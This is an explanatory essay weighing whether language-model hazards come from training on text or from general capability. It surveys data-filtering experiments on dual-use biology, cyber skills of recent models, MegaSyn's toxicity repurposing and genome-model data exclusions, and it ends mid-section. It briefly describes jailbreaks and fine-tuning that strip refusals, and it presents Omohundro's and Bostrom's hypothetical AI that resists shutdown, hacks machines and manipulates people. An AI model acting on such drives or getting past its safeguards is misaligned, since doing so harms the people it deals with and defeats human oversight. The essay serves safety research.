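# Are the hazards of language models caused by text training or by general capability?

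## What the claim says and how it could be tested

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that first learns to predict text and is then usually trained further to follow instructions and do tasks. Critics blame text training, meaning learning from a large body of human writing, for three hazards: the models contain dangerous knowledge, they can persuade people, and it takes developers little extra work to turn them into systems that act on their own. The usual reply is that any sufficiently general AI would pose all three hazards, so the training method is not to blame. Both positions are claims about cause, and neither is clear until it specifies what the language model is being compared with.

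### How developers train a language model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict its data. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that the fragment that did come next gets a higher probability. Over an enormous amount of text, the model learns whatever helps prediction, including grammar, facts, styles of argument and how an angry customer answers a letter.

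Post-training covers all later training that shapes behaviour. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a collection of good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer or takes a step and receives a score, called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests.

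How much each training stage contributes affects where the blame should go. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who expects a different kind of AI to succeed language models, gives a partly made-up illustration. Suppose a user asks for a difficult mathematical proof. A network with random parameters might produce it with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. After pretraining the probability might be 0.1%, after reinforcement learning from human or AI ratings 1%, and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers 30%. On those numbers, pretraining supplies 47 of the roughly 49.5 powers of ten between the random network and a 30% success rate. But a user would notice only the climb from 0.1% to 30%, which turns a useless tool into a useful one. One person could therefore use these guesses to argue that text is the source of nearly everything, and another to argue that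 reinforcement learning made the ability usable. Byrnes takes the first view of current models, but adds that it may stop being true if developers scale up reinforcement learning far enough.

### The three hazards

A hazard is a property of a system that could cause harm. The risk also depends on who uses the system, what it can access and what safeguards are in place.

Most dangerous knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can serve both legitimate work and serious harm. An account of how a virus spreads between hosts, for example, helps a vaccine developer and could help an attacker. Much of this knowledge is in textbooks and journals, so a model that predicts scientific writing well will have absorbed some of it. The obvious countermeasure is data filtering, which means removing selected material from the training data before training.

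A system's skill at persuasion depends partly on its human model, which is its internal representation of how people think, choose and react. Human writing provides plenty of evidence for building one, because it includes appeals, arguments and sales pitches along with people's replies.

The remaining hazard is agentification, which means turning a system that predicts or answers into one that acts autonomously towards goals over many steps. Developers commonly do this by placing the model inside a program that passes its outputs to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and feeds the results back in as new text. Critics say that text training makes this conversion far too easy.

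Generality is the ability to do well, or to learn to do well, across many different tasks. A paradigm is a broad way of building AI, such as text-pretrained models or agents that learn from scratch by reinforcement learning. A paradigm-specific hazard is one that an equally general AI built in another way would not have. The critics' claim holds only if at least one of the three hazards is paradigm-specific.

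### The charge, the rejoinder and a dissent

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus are probably the best-known critics of the language-model approach. According to *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, both think language models are where the field went wrong. LeCun thinks the first AI with abilities as broad as a human's may come from deep learning (training many-layered neural networks), but not from language models. Marcus expects it to come from deep learning combined with something else. Their criticism is that language models lack the capability to reach general intelligence, which is a different worry from thinking them dangerous.

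The hazard charge adds another reason to think that training on text was a mistake. In its strongest form, the argument is that a developer who trains on the open web doesn't really choose what the model learns. The web includes organic chemistry, confidence tricks and server administration, and the model learns them all because each helps it predict text. A developer who built a general system some other way would have to add each of these subjects deliberately, and could choose not to.

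The rejoinder is that language models do learn these things, but how they learn them doesn't matter. On this view, a system that can do almost any intellectual task can do chemistry. If it deals with people, it will learn how they react, and if it can plan, somebody will give it a goal. People who argue this way can cite earlier authorities, particularly Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who both expected such abilities from advanced AI of any kind.

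A third group, which includes Byrnes, thinks that text training makes AI safer. Byrnes agrees with the critics that language models get their abilities mainly by imitating human text, but he draws the opposite conclusion about safety because he thinks imitation brings ordinary human decency along with competence. He argues that a general agent that learned by reinforcement alone would study people as it studies any other mechanism in its surroundings, as something to exploit. He describes that agent as "yet-to-be-invented", so he is comparing an existing system with one he can only reason about.

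*The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds further reasons. Language models can talk, and have learned a great deal about human values, long before they are capable enough to take control of anything. Developers can question them during training. Their progress depends on huge amounts of computing power, which limits the pace and the number of competitors. One reader replied that language models, like deep neural networks in general, are unusually opaque, and that older rule-based AI would be much easier to analyse. Early speech and early knowledge of human values plausibly depend on training on text, but the need for computing power and the opacity would come with any very large neural network, even one trained without text.

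### What Omohundro and Bostrom predicted

The rejoinder's best historical evidence is that people forecast most of these hazards before modern language models existed. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a robot whose only goal is to play chess would, without careful design, resist being turned off, break into other machines, copy itself and acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety. It would not need malice to do this, because being turned off would stop it from playing chess and more computers would help it play better. Omohundro expected such drives in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design", unless the designers explicitly counteracted them. In another version of the example, on his site Self-Aware Systems, the robot learns about the internet, has a motive to break into connected computers, and has "no qualms about manipulating" those it deals with.

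Philosophers and computer scientists now use the term "instrumental convergence" for the general thesis that agents with very different goals find many of the same means useful. An essay in Scientific American gives the example of a robot that is ordered to fetch coffee and therefore has a reason to disable its own off switch. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists better cognition, better technology and more resources among the means that Omohundro and Bostrom expected a superintelligence to seek.

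Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) shifted the focus from motives to skills. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8* lists the six abilities he thought would matter most to an AI seeking control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He did not assume that a system would start with all six. An AI that was good at AI research might, for example, build its own social skills.

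These forecasts are some evidence for the rejoinder, because they show that people had thought of persuasion and hacking by machines before chatbots arrived. But they match the present dispute too loosely to support it fully. Bostrom's list has no separate entry for dual-use knowledge. The closest entry, technology research, is about inventing things, while the complaint against language models is largely that they recall what others have written down. Bostrom also counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do together, and a chatbot that writes good scam letters falls far short of that.

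The logic also has a gap, because instrumental convergence gives an agent a reason to manipulate people but not the ability to do it. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, treats these as separate premises, one about the power to bring the world's resources under control and another about convergent means. Omohundro's robot must first learn that the internet exists, and it must learn what people are like before it can manipulate them. The dispute over text is about where it learns these things.

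Both men's arguments also met objections. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post by Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, argued that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the chess moves its makers defined, so extra computing power could never lead it to strategies in the outside world. This seems right about real chess programs, and it clarifies that Omohundro's prediction is about systems that can already act outside the game. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist whose review is quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equal gain in power. If he is right, generality guarantees less than the rejoinder implies.

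### Three meanings of "caused by generality"

The claim that generality causes a hazard may mean that every general AI would have it, however the hazard arises. For example, a general AI trained without text might spend its first week online reading and gain the same knowledge as a language model. One general AI without the hazard would refute the claim.

The speaker may instead mean that general capability alone produces the hazard, even without any record of what people know or how they behave. This is a much stronger claim, and the history of our own species is evidence against it. A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion observed that humans of 20,000 years ago were about as intelligent as we are but had few of our capabilities, because those accumulated through culture. Another answered that early humans had still spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. I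 think both are right, since intelligence made early humans adaptable but chemistry depended on accumulated knowledge.

The remaining meaning is comparative. It holds that text training makes no difference to the hazard *compared with a stated alternative*, and the answer can reverse when the alternative changes. For example, a language model might be able to write a convincing scam letter to a pensioner. If the alternative is another general AI, built without text but able to deal with people, that system could presumably write the letter too once it had learned the language, so text training adds little. If the alternative is a set of narrow tools, such as a chess engine, a route planner and a weather model, none of them can write the letter, so the language model accounts for the whole hazard. If the alternative is no such AI at all, the model's contribution is whatever it adds to what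 the swindler could do with his own wits and a search engine.

People on the two sides tend to assume different alternatives without saying so. The rejoinder works when language models are compared with the other general AI. The charge is most convincing when they are compared with the narrow tools, but those tools lack both the text training and the generality, so the comparison can't show which of the two causes the hazards. The term "another general AI" is also vague. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* describes AI methods as a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010 and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. An alternative that branched off in 2017 might still learn from human writing, while one that branched off in the 1950s might share almost nothing with a chatbot.

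### The missing comparison

In a clean experiment, researchers would build two equally general systems, one trained on text and one not, and compare their hazards. They cannot do this because developers have trained all of today's most general systems on text. The central confound is that text training and generality increase together, so a hazard in those systems could come from either.

| | General | Narrow |
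|---|---|---|
| **Learned from text** | The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar products | A small language model that does few tasks well; a speech transcriber |
| **Learned without text** | Nearly empty | Chess and video-game systems; weather models; models of proteins and genomes |

Studying a general system trained without text would settle the question. Researchers have tried to build one by training agents from scratch in simulated worlds, but none has come close to the breadth of a language model. Nothing suggests that such a system is impossible. The human brain is a general learner that doesn't need pretraining on the web, although people do grow up surrounded by other people's speech.

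A little algebra shows how much the gap costs. Write H for the size of some hazard in a given kind of system. The difference between a language model and a narrow tool that never saw text then splits in two:

H(text, general) − H(no text, narrow) = [H(text, general) − H(no text, general)] + [H(no text, general) − H(no text, narrow)]

The bracket that holds generality fixed is the contribution of text, and the one that leaves text out is the contribution of generality. Both contain H(no text, general), the hazard of a general system trained without text, which nobody can measure. Dividing the total difference using narrow systems trained on text instead would make every term observable. But this would measure how much text matters for a transcriber or a very small model, and the result may not apply to a system that can plan and converse.

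The EU's AI Act raises a related problem, because it puts duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models" and companies need to know whether their models qualify. The Act defines these models by their "significant generality" and their competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an indicative criterion that is easy to check. A model counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps) and if it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly that much computation. The Commission includes language because it believes models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that "No other modality confers such a wide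 range of capabilities."

The criterion is based on what a model can produce, regardless of what it was trained on. A speech transcriber trained with 10²⁴ operations meets it but falls outside the category because it does only one thing, while a model that fails it may still count if it proves to be general. The law therefore allows for models in the nearly empty cell, though none of the Commission's worked examples belongs there. Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), points out that "significant generality" remains undefined. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they set out how the Commission interprets the Act. The Commission enforces the duties from 2 August 2026 and can impose fines, according to its *General FAQ*.

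This is weak evidence about cause, because the Commission wanted a workable rule and concedes that training compute is an imperfect proxy for generality. But its reasoning exposes a weakness in the rejoinder. If language is what makes a model general, then text training would cause the hazard by producing generality, and evidence for one cause would not count against the other.

### Four tests

Because the decisive comparison is out of reach, the evidence has to come from partial ones. In the most direct of these, researchers train two models in the same way, except that they filter chosen material out of one model's training set, and then test both for the ability in question. If the filtered model lacks the ability, that material was necessary for a model of that size and kind. If the filtered model still has the ability, it may have pieced it together from the remaining text, so the result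 doesn't show that it needed no text. A filtered model with a search engine can also look up what it never learned, so researchers have to test the whole system that people would use as well as the model alone.

Another test is to look for the hazards in systems that were never trained on text. A single clear case would show that text is not necessary for that hazard. Finding none would be only weak evidence that text is necessary, because nearly all these systems are narrow and might lack the hazard for that reason alone.

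Another test is to measure how capable a system is in other ways when a hazard appears, and how much computing power and extra human effort the hazard takes to produce. These differences matter even if both paradigms eventually produce skilled persuaders. One might do so at a modest level of general capability, as a by-product of training for something else, while the other does so late and only after deliberate work. Bostrom's imagined AI builds its social skills once it is already very good at AI research, whereas a language model has some from the start. When an ability appears early and takes little computing power or effort, more people can have it and there is less time to prepare. Text training could therefore make the world more dangerous even if every general AI would eventually gain the same abilities.

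The last test is whether developers can remove the hazard and keep the model general. If they can, the claim that any general AI must have the hazard is false. If every attempt also damages a wide range of harmless abilities, the hazard is probably part of generality itself, at least in that paradigm. The result may well differ between hazards. It seems a model could lack the synthesis route for one nerve agent and still be general, whereas a sense of how people react is hard to remove from a system that should also teach, negotiate or comfort. Much also depends on how broadly researchers test the remaining abilities, since a narrow set of benchmarks can miss the damage.

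## Dangerous knowledge in text-trained models and what filtering removes

Dangerous knowledge is the easiest of the three hazards to trace to a source, because several teams have run the filtering test on it. Developers collect hundreds of millions of documents, largely from the web, and people read only a tiny sample of them. Without a filter, reviews of virus research stay in the training data along with everything else.

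Training then rewards the model for learning what those reviews contain. For example, when the next word in a passage is the name of the protein that lets a virus enter a cell, grammar narrows the options to nouns, but the model can give the right noun a high probability only if it has learned the fact. How much it learns depends on how much of this text it is trained on. Rathi and Radford (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that even their largest models did poorly on medical questions after training on a general sample of the web, so they switched to a selection of educational text that included enough biomedical writing.

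A user can retrieve a fact from the model just by asking a question that the fact would naturally follow. Developers use post-training to teach the model to refuse dangerous questions, but the knowledge stays in the parameters. Users can often get around a refusal with a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat it, and anyone with the parameters can fine-tune the model to stop refusing. Filtering is meant to keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place.

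### Filtering out dual-use biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to protect open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. They trained several models from scratch with the same design, 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of text, and varied how the text was filtered. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions, written by specialists, about biology that is fairly harmless in itself but related to dangerous work. They did not test whether a model could help make a weapon.

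The filter first checked training documents against a list of key terms, which another language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms passed without further checks, which cleared about 92% of the collection using very little computation. A small classifier then checked whether each remaining document was about the dual-use topics or only shared some vocabulary with them. This took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of the documents there.

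A model that knows nothing about a subject can still score above chance on a multiple-choice test. On WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version that never shows the model the options together and instead compares the probability it assigns to each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. On the cleaned multiple-choice test, they scored below the unfiltered model, but not as low as models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen material. The filtered models' scores stayed about the same on exam questions in 53 other subjects and on tests of common sense and reading.

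The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the missing topics. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as earlier post-training safeguards had. O'Brien and colleagues concede that the attack was small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They think an attacker would find it harder to assemble good text, because the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

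A milder test, fine-tuning the models on unrelated Wikipedia text, is more informative about cause. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, and the models it had been applied to showed dual-use knowledge again, so they must have had it all along. The filtered models' scores did not change, although the fine-tuning should have restored access to the knowledge if it had been suppressed in the same way.

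### Filtering word by word

A document-level filter must keep or discard each document whole, but a model can learn from small fragments in the documents that are kept. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few for dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. In one version, the training algorithm ignored the model's predictions of medical tokens but left those tokens visible as context. A more drastic version replaced them with a blank placeholder.

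The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering by token slightly reduced their performance in biology and had no noticeable effect in other subjects. Asked a health question, one filtered model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria", but the models' answers to ordinary requests remained about as good as before.

The researchers measured the effect by calculating how much less computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. It would need over 7,000 times less than the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with placeholders, and about 30 times less than the one trained with document filtering. Under the standard recipe, developers increase parameters and training text together, so computing power grows roughly with the square of the parameter count. By that conversion, token filtering left the model about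 as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model with some 20 million parameters, and document filtering left it about as good as one with about 330 million.

The gap widened with size. Suppose that the prediction error on medical text follows a power law in the training compute C, falling as A·C^(−a) without filtering and as B·C^(−b) with it. An unfiltered model matches the filtered one at a smaller compute C′, where A·C′^(−a) = B·C^(−b). Rearranging gives the slowdown:

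C / C′ = (B/A)^(1/a) · C^(1 − b/a)

Rathi and Radford found that filtering lowers the exponent (b < a), so the slowdown grows with C. But if b is above zero, the filtered model's error still falls as C grows. A larger filtered model is therefore further behind an unfiltered model of the same size, though it may still contain more medical knowledge than a smaller filtered model.

### Confining and suppressing the knowledge

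Filters make many mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of its target documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are targets. They propose selective gradient masking instead, which lets the model learn the subject but confines that knowledge to parameters that developers can delete.

The researchers reserve a few components in each layer of the network. When a training passage is labelled "biology", only the reserved parameters change. When the label names another subject, the method switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text can change any of the network's parameters. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

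The researchers tested this method on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. For any given level of other knowledge, the method removed more biology knowledge than filtering out the biology articles did, but it slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject, compared with 85 to 92 million for filtered models and 13 million for a model treated with a standard unlearning method (post-training meant to erase knowledge).

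A separate experiment with children's stories in English and Spanish tested the method when labels were missing. The researchers left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, yet after the deletion the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. Training on the unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the reserved parameters, even though nothing forced it to. Because a single training run yields one model with the subject and another without it, the method shows quite directly that a network can store a subject apart from most of its other knowledge, though these networks were very small.

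In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) first filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They measured how much medical research text each model then had to be trained on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At about a billion parameters, the model trained with these reversed steps needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as the 0.10 million needed by a model with filtering alone. At 113 million parameters, it needed only about three times as many as the filtered model.

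The extra resistance from training against medicine matters more for security than for the question of cause. That training damages the model's handling of the subject, so the result doesn't show what missing text alone would do. The figure for filtering alone, 0.10 million tokens, is more relevant, and it suggests that filtering adds little resistance, since that is about the length of a novel. But predicting research papers depends partly on their style, which a model can pick up quickly, so the model may have learned the style of medical papers without learning much medicine.

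| Study | Largest model | Subject removed | Effect on other abilities | Text needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Dual-use biology | No loss found outside biology | Still resistant after 305 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Slight loss in biology | 13 times as much as after unlearning |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | General learning about 6% slower | 92 million tokens |
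| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Small general loss, larger loss in biology | 2.09 million tokens |

The relearning figures can't be compared across studies because the teams used different texts and definitions of recovery. Glarou and Jaggi's models recovered the knowledge after far fewer tokens than the others, but this doesn't show that their method is weaker.

### From the experiments to a cause

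The *Deep Ignorance* models provide the clearest evidence about cause. The filtered and unfiltered models have the same design, number of parameters and amount of training; the researchers changed only the text. Both kinds do about equally well in law, physics and common sense, so by these tests they are equally general. Yet the filtered models do much worse on dual-use biology. General capability can't explain that gap, so in models of this kind the knowledge comes from the data.

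This refutes the strong form of the reply, that general capability produces dangerous knowledge without any record of what people know. It also means developers can remove this hazard and keep the model general, at least at this size.

This only partly supports the critics, because the filtered models are language models too. They learned by the same method from more than 90% of the same documents, and did not acquire the knowledge. A model learns dual-use biology because its developer chose to train it on everything, and a developer can choose otherwise. The critics are still right that models acquire this knowledge by default, since a developer who wants to exclude virology has to think of it in advance, define it and find it in hundreds of millions of documents, and any subject the developer forgets will stay in the training data.

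The argument also depends on how general the models are. A model that answers school and university exam questions at this level is much broader than a chess engine, but it can't carry out a research project. O'Brien and colleagues did not even train their models to follow instructions. They warn that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

### When the model can look things up

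O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use the missing material when someone supplied it. They had another language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The models answered the questions once from memory and once with the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking stopped them from using it, but no defence worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

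This doesn't change the conclusion about the source of the knowledge, since the facts still come from text, only later. It does support the weaker form of the rejoinder, that every general AI ends up with the hazard one way or another, because a system that reads well doesn't need to have memorised material it can look up. Filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out of a general system only while the system can't access the missing material.

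It is less clear how much danger this adds. The researchers wrote questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract, so the test measures reading comprehension. Planning real work from many specialist papers takes background knowledge that a filtered model may lack. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can give the model a search engine can search for himself, so the model may add little. That seems right for a single fact in one paper, but it is less convincing when the useful material is spread over hundreds of papers, because a system that can read and combine them would save a person months.

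A company that keeps its model on its own servers could use this by offering a filtered model to everyone and connecting it to a database of dual-use biology only for users it trusts. The developer of an open-weight model can't control who connects it to such a database.

### Facts pieced together from hints

A filter might remove every statement of a fact and still leave enough clues for the model to work it out. Suppose a collection of documents never names a certain town but gives its distance from a dozen others. A model that learned those distances might be able to identify the town.

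*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) showed that models can make inferences of this sort. After fine-tuning on five kinds of task in which the training examples only implied some piece of information, language models could state it outright and use it in new tasks, without first writing out any reasoning. This sometimes worked even when giving a model the same examples in its prompt did not. GPT-4 also did better than the older GPT-3.5, so the ability may grow as models improve.

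*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends the idea to explanation, describing models that use facts from earlier training to interpret later examples. It also cites work in which models fine-tuned to behave in a certain way could describe that behaviour when asked.

These results show that a model can learn a fact its training text never states. But the researchers built their training sets around one hidden piece of information and included many examples that pointed to it. The ordinary documents left after filtering are much less helpful. They may mention a virus hundreds of times in passing without giving enough information to work out the result of a particular experiment, and if the clues fit several answers, a model can't infer which is right. The filtering experiments partly test this. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, including plenty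 of general science, and still scored at about chance on the stricter version of the questions, so any remaining hints were not enough for models of that size.

A much stronger model might manage more. Treutlein and colleagues called for more realistic and safety-relevant tests, and for closer study of the effect of model size. A direct test would filter a subject out of the training data for a series of increasingly capable models, then check whether the more capable ones begin to answer questions whose answers appear in none of the remaining documents.

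### Whether larger models would behave the same way

All these models are far smaller than those in everyday use. Each *Deep Ignorance* model took about 2 × 10²² operations to train, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than a quarter of the European Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, which leading models far exceed. Several large developers say that they filter harmful content from their training data, but when *Deep Ignorance* appeared, none had said precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

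Current results don't firmly establish how well filtering will work on larger models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering had more effect as models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few samples the filter misses. Shilov and colleagues cite work on data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data) in which the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same holds for knowledge, larger training sets will need more accurate filters, since a filter with a fixed error rate lets through more documents from a larger set. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines whether the trend Rathi and Radford found carries over to models of biological sequences, which is also an open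 question.

Even if filtering fails at large scale, text training may still be the source of a model's dangerous knowledge, since the model could have learned virology from 50 documents the filter missed. The source would be different only if the model worked out the facts from general principles or found them by running its own experiments.

### Finding software flaws

Many facts in biology, such as which animals a virus infects, had to be observed. But someone who can read code, trace what happens to an input and notice a case the programmer forgot can find a security flaw in a program without having read about computer security. Programmers use the same skills to fix ordinary bugs.

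Hacking skill is hard to filter out of training data. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier removes text *about* a subject, while some of the text that builds an ability may never mention it. For hacking, this would include a lot of ordinary code. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts, which come from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Filtering out writing about AI raises similar doubts, because it aims to change a model's motives.

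None of the four filtering studies removed security text and then measured coding ability. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic, which has tried to limit the cyber skills of some of its Claude models. According to ITPro, the company said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" while training Claude Opus 4.7, released in 2026. The Decoder reported that the model was much better at coding. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged that its overall capabilities had improved but its cyber ability was similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. This suggests that developers can hold cyber ability roughly level while a model gets better at other things, but not that they can remove it.

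Anthropic left cyber-focused training out of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, but the model's cyber performance still rose. Quartz (2026) reported that in the company's test on open-source software, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest cyber model at the time. But Opus 5 turned its findings into working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presents this gap as deliberate. In the Opus 5 system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic wrote that any cyber skill "likely reflects general capability gains rather than targeted training". It gave much the same explanation for the smaller Sonnet 5.

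The split makes sense if finding flaws is mostly good programming, while exploiting them takes practice that ordinary coding doesn't provide. But Mythos 5 is a different and more expensive model, so its lead in writing exploits may come partly from greater general ability. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi attributes only part of the gap to the missing training. The figures also come from the company that sells both models. Most importantly, leaving out cyber exercises doesn't filter security text out of the training data. Opus 5 may well have learned from security manuals and reports of past attacks, so its results show that a model can become good at finding flaws without special training, but not that it could do so without reading about them.

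An independent evaluation also suggests that skill matters more than recalled knowledge. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line, on simulated networks, the model's performance kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. More attempts and more working time help a model search through a complicated system much more than they help it recall a fact it never learned.

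A developer can therefore probably produce a capable model that knows little about dangerous viruses, as long as nobody supplies the missing papers. A model that writes excellent software but can't find flaws in it seems much less likely, because checking code for errors is part of writing it well. If that is right, general programming ability produces much of the cyber hazard, and an AI that learned to program without human text would pose that hazard too.

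## Dangerous capability in models trained on molecules, proteins and genomes

Nobody has built an AI system that programs well without training on human writing, but chemists and biologists have built many narrower systems trained on scientific data instead. If one of these can help someone design a weapon, then that ability requires neither text training nor general capability.

### A drug-discovery program that rewarded toxicity

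The best-known demonstration predates ChatGPT. In 2020, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that looks for rare-disease drugs, was invited to tell a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons how someone could misuse AI drug-discovery software. The company's program, MegaSyn, proposes molecules and scores them, normally deducting points for predicted toxicity. Two of its scientists, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity instead.

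According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, MegaSyn then proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. They included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the program rated as more toxic than the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that they had never considered the danger themselves and published the result as a "wake-up call" to others in their field.

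MegaSyn is a narrow system trained on chemical data, and it couldn't explain its proposals in words. Its information about toxicity came from data the company used to keep drugs safe, and the harmful goal came from the people running it, so neither came from human writing.

A high toxicity score is only a prediction, and nobody tested these molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a program and how many candidates it then finds, but did not show that the new molecules are poisonous. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory could fail in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought a long list of candidates could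 still speed up the making of weapons. Both could be right, because a list saves time only for someone who can make and test the molecules on it.

Computed scores can also mislead in ordinary drug research. In *A case study of the application of AI to early stage drug discovery*, ChatGPT proposed chemically plausible drug candidates when asked, despite having no special training in drug design. But when researchers assessed close relatives of some of these molecules by two standard methods, one predicted strong binding to the target and the other predicted weak activity. The study also shows that a general model trained on text can do some of what MegaSyn does, so very different kinds of training can produce similar abilities.

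### Genome models and the viruses left out of them

Biologists often call their models "protein language models" or "genomic language models". These models learn from sequences of amino acids or DNA, not from writing, but the training method is much the same as for text. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that Evo 2, a large model of DNA, learns to predict the next nucleotide (one of the four chemical letters of DNA) the way a chatbot's model learns to predict the next word. Genome models therefore separate learning by prediction from learning from human writing, which always occur together in a chatbot.

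A model trained to predict DNA can learn enough biology to help design new genes. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* (2025) describes work with Evo, a model trained on the DNA of bacteria and other simple cells. Genes with related functions tend to sit close together in these genomes, so the researchers prompted Evo with a stretch of DNA and used its continuations to design new genes with similar functions. Its successor, Evo 2, learned from 9 trillion base pairs of DNA from every branch of life, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). In the Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, Anthony Costa of NVIDIA, a partner in the project, claims that Evo 2 "generalizes across more known biology than any other model to date".

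As a safety measure, Evo 2's developers left out of its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and related organisms), including human viruses. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that the exclusion made Evo 2 worse at modelling human viruses and making predictions about them. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that the model produced only random DNA when researchers prompted it for the missing viruses. Its broad training on the rest of biology did not make up for the missing data.

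It is harder to say how much of the weakness the filter caused. A later team improved some of the model's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on viral genomes, but could not compare it with a full-sized Evo 2 trained on the excluded viruses from the start, because none exists.

### Protein models with and without viral data

Aaron Maiwald and colleagues made the missing comparison with proteins in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). They used the design of ESM-2, a widely used model that learns by predicting hidden amino acids in protein sequences. They trained it from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 50 million sequences, then repeated the training with viral proteins removed. The narrowest of their four filters removed only the proteins of virus families that infect humans, 0.11% of the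 data. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, 4.8% of the data. The 3-billion-parameter models were expensive to train, so the team tried only the two widest filters at that size.

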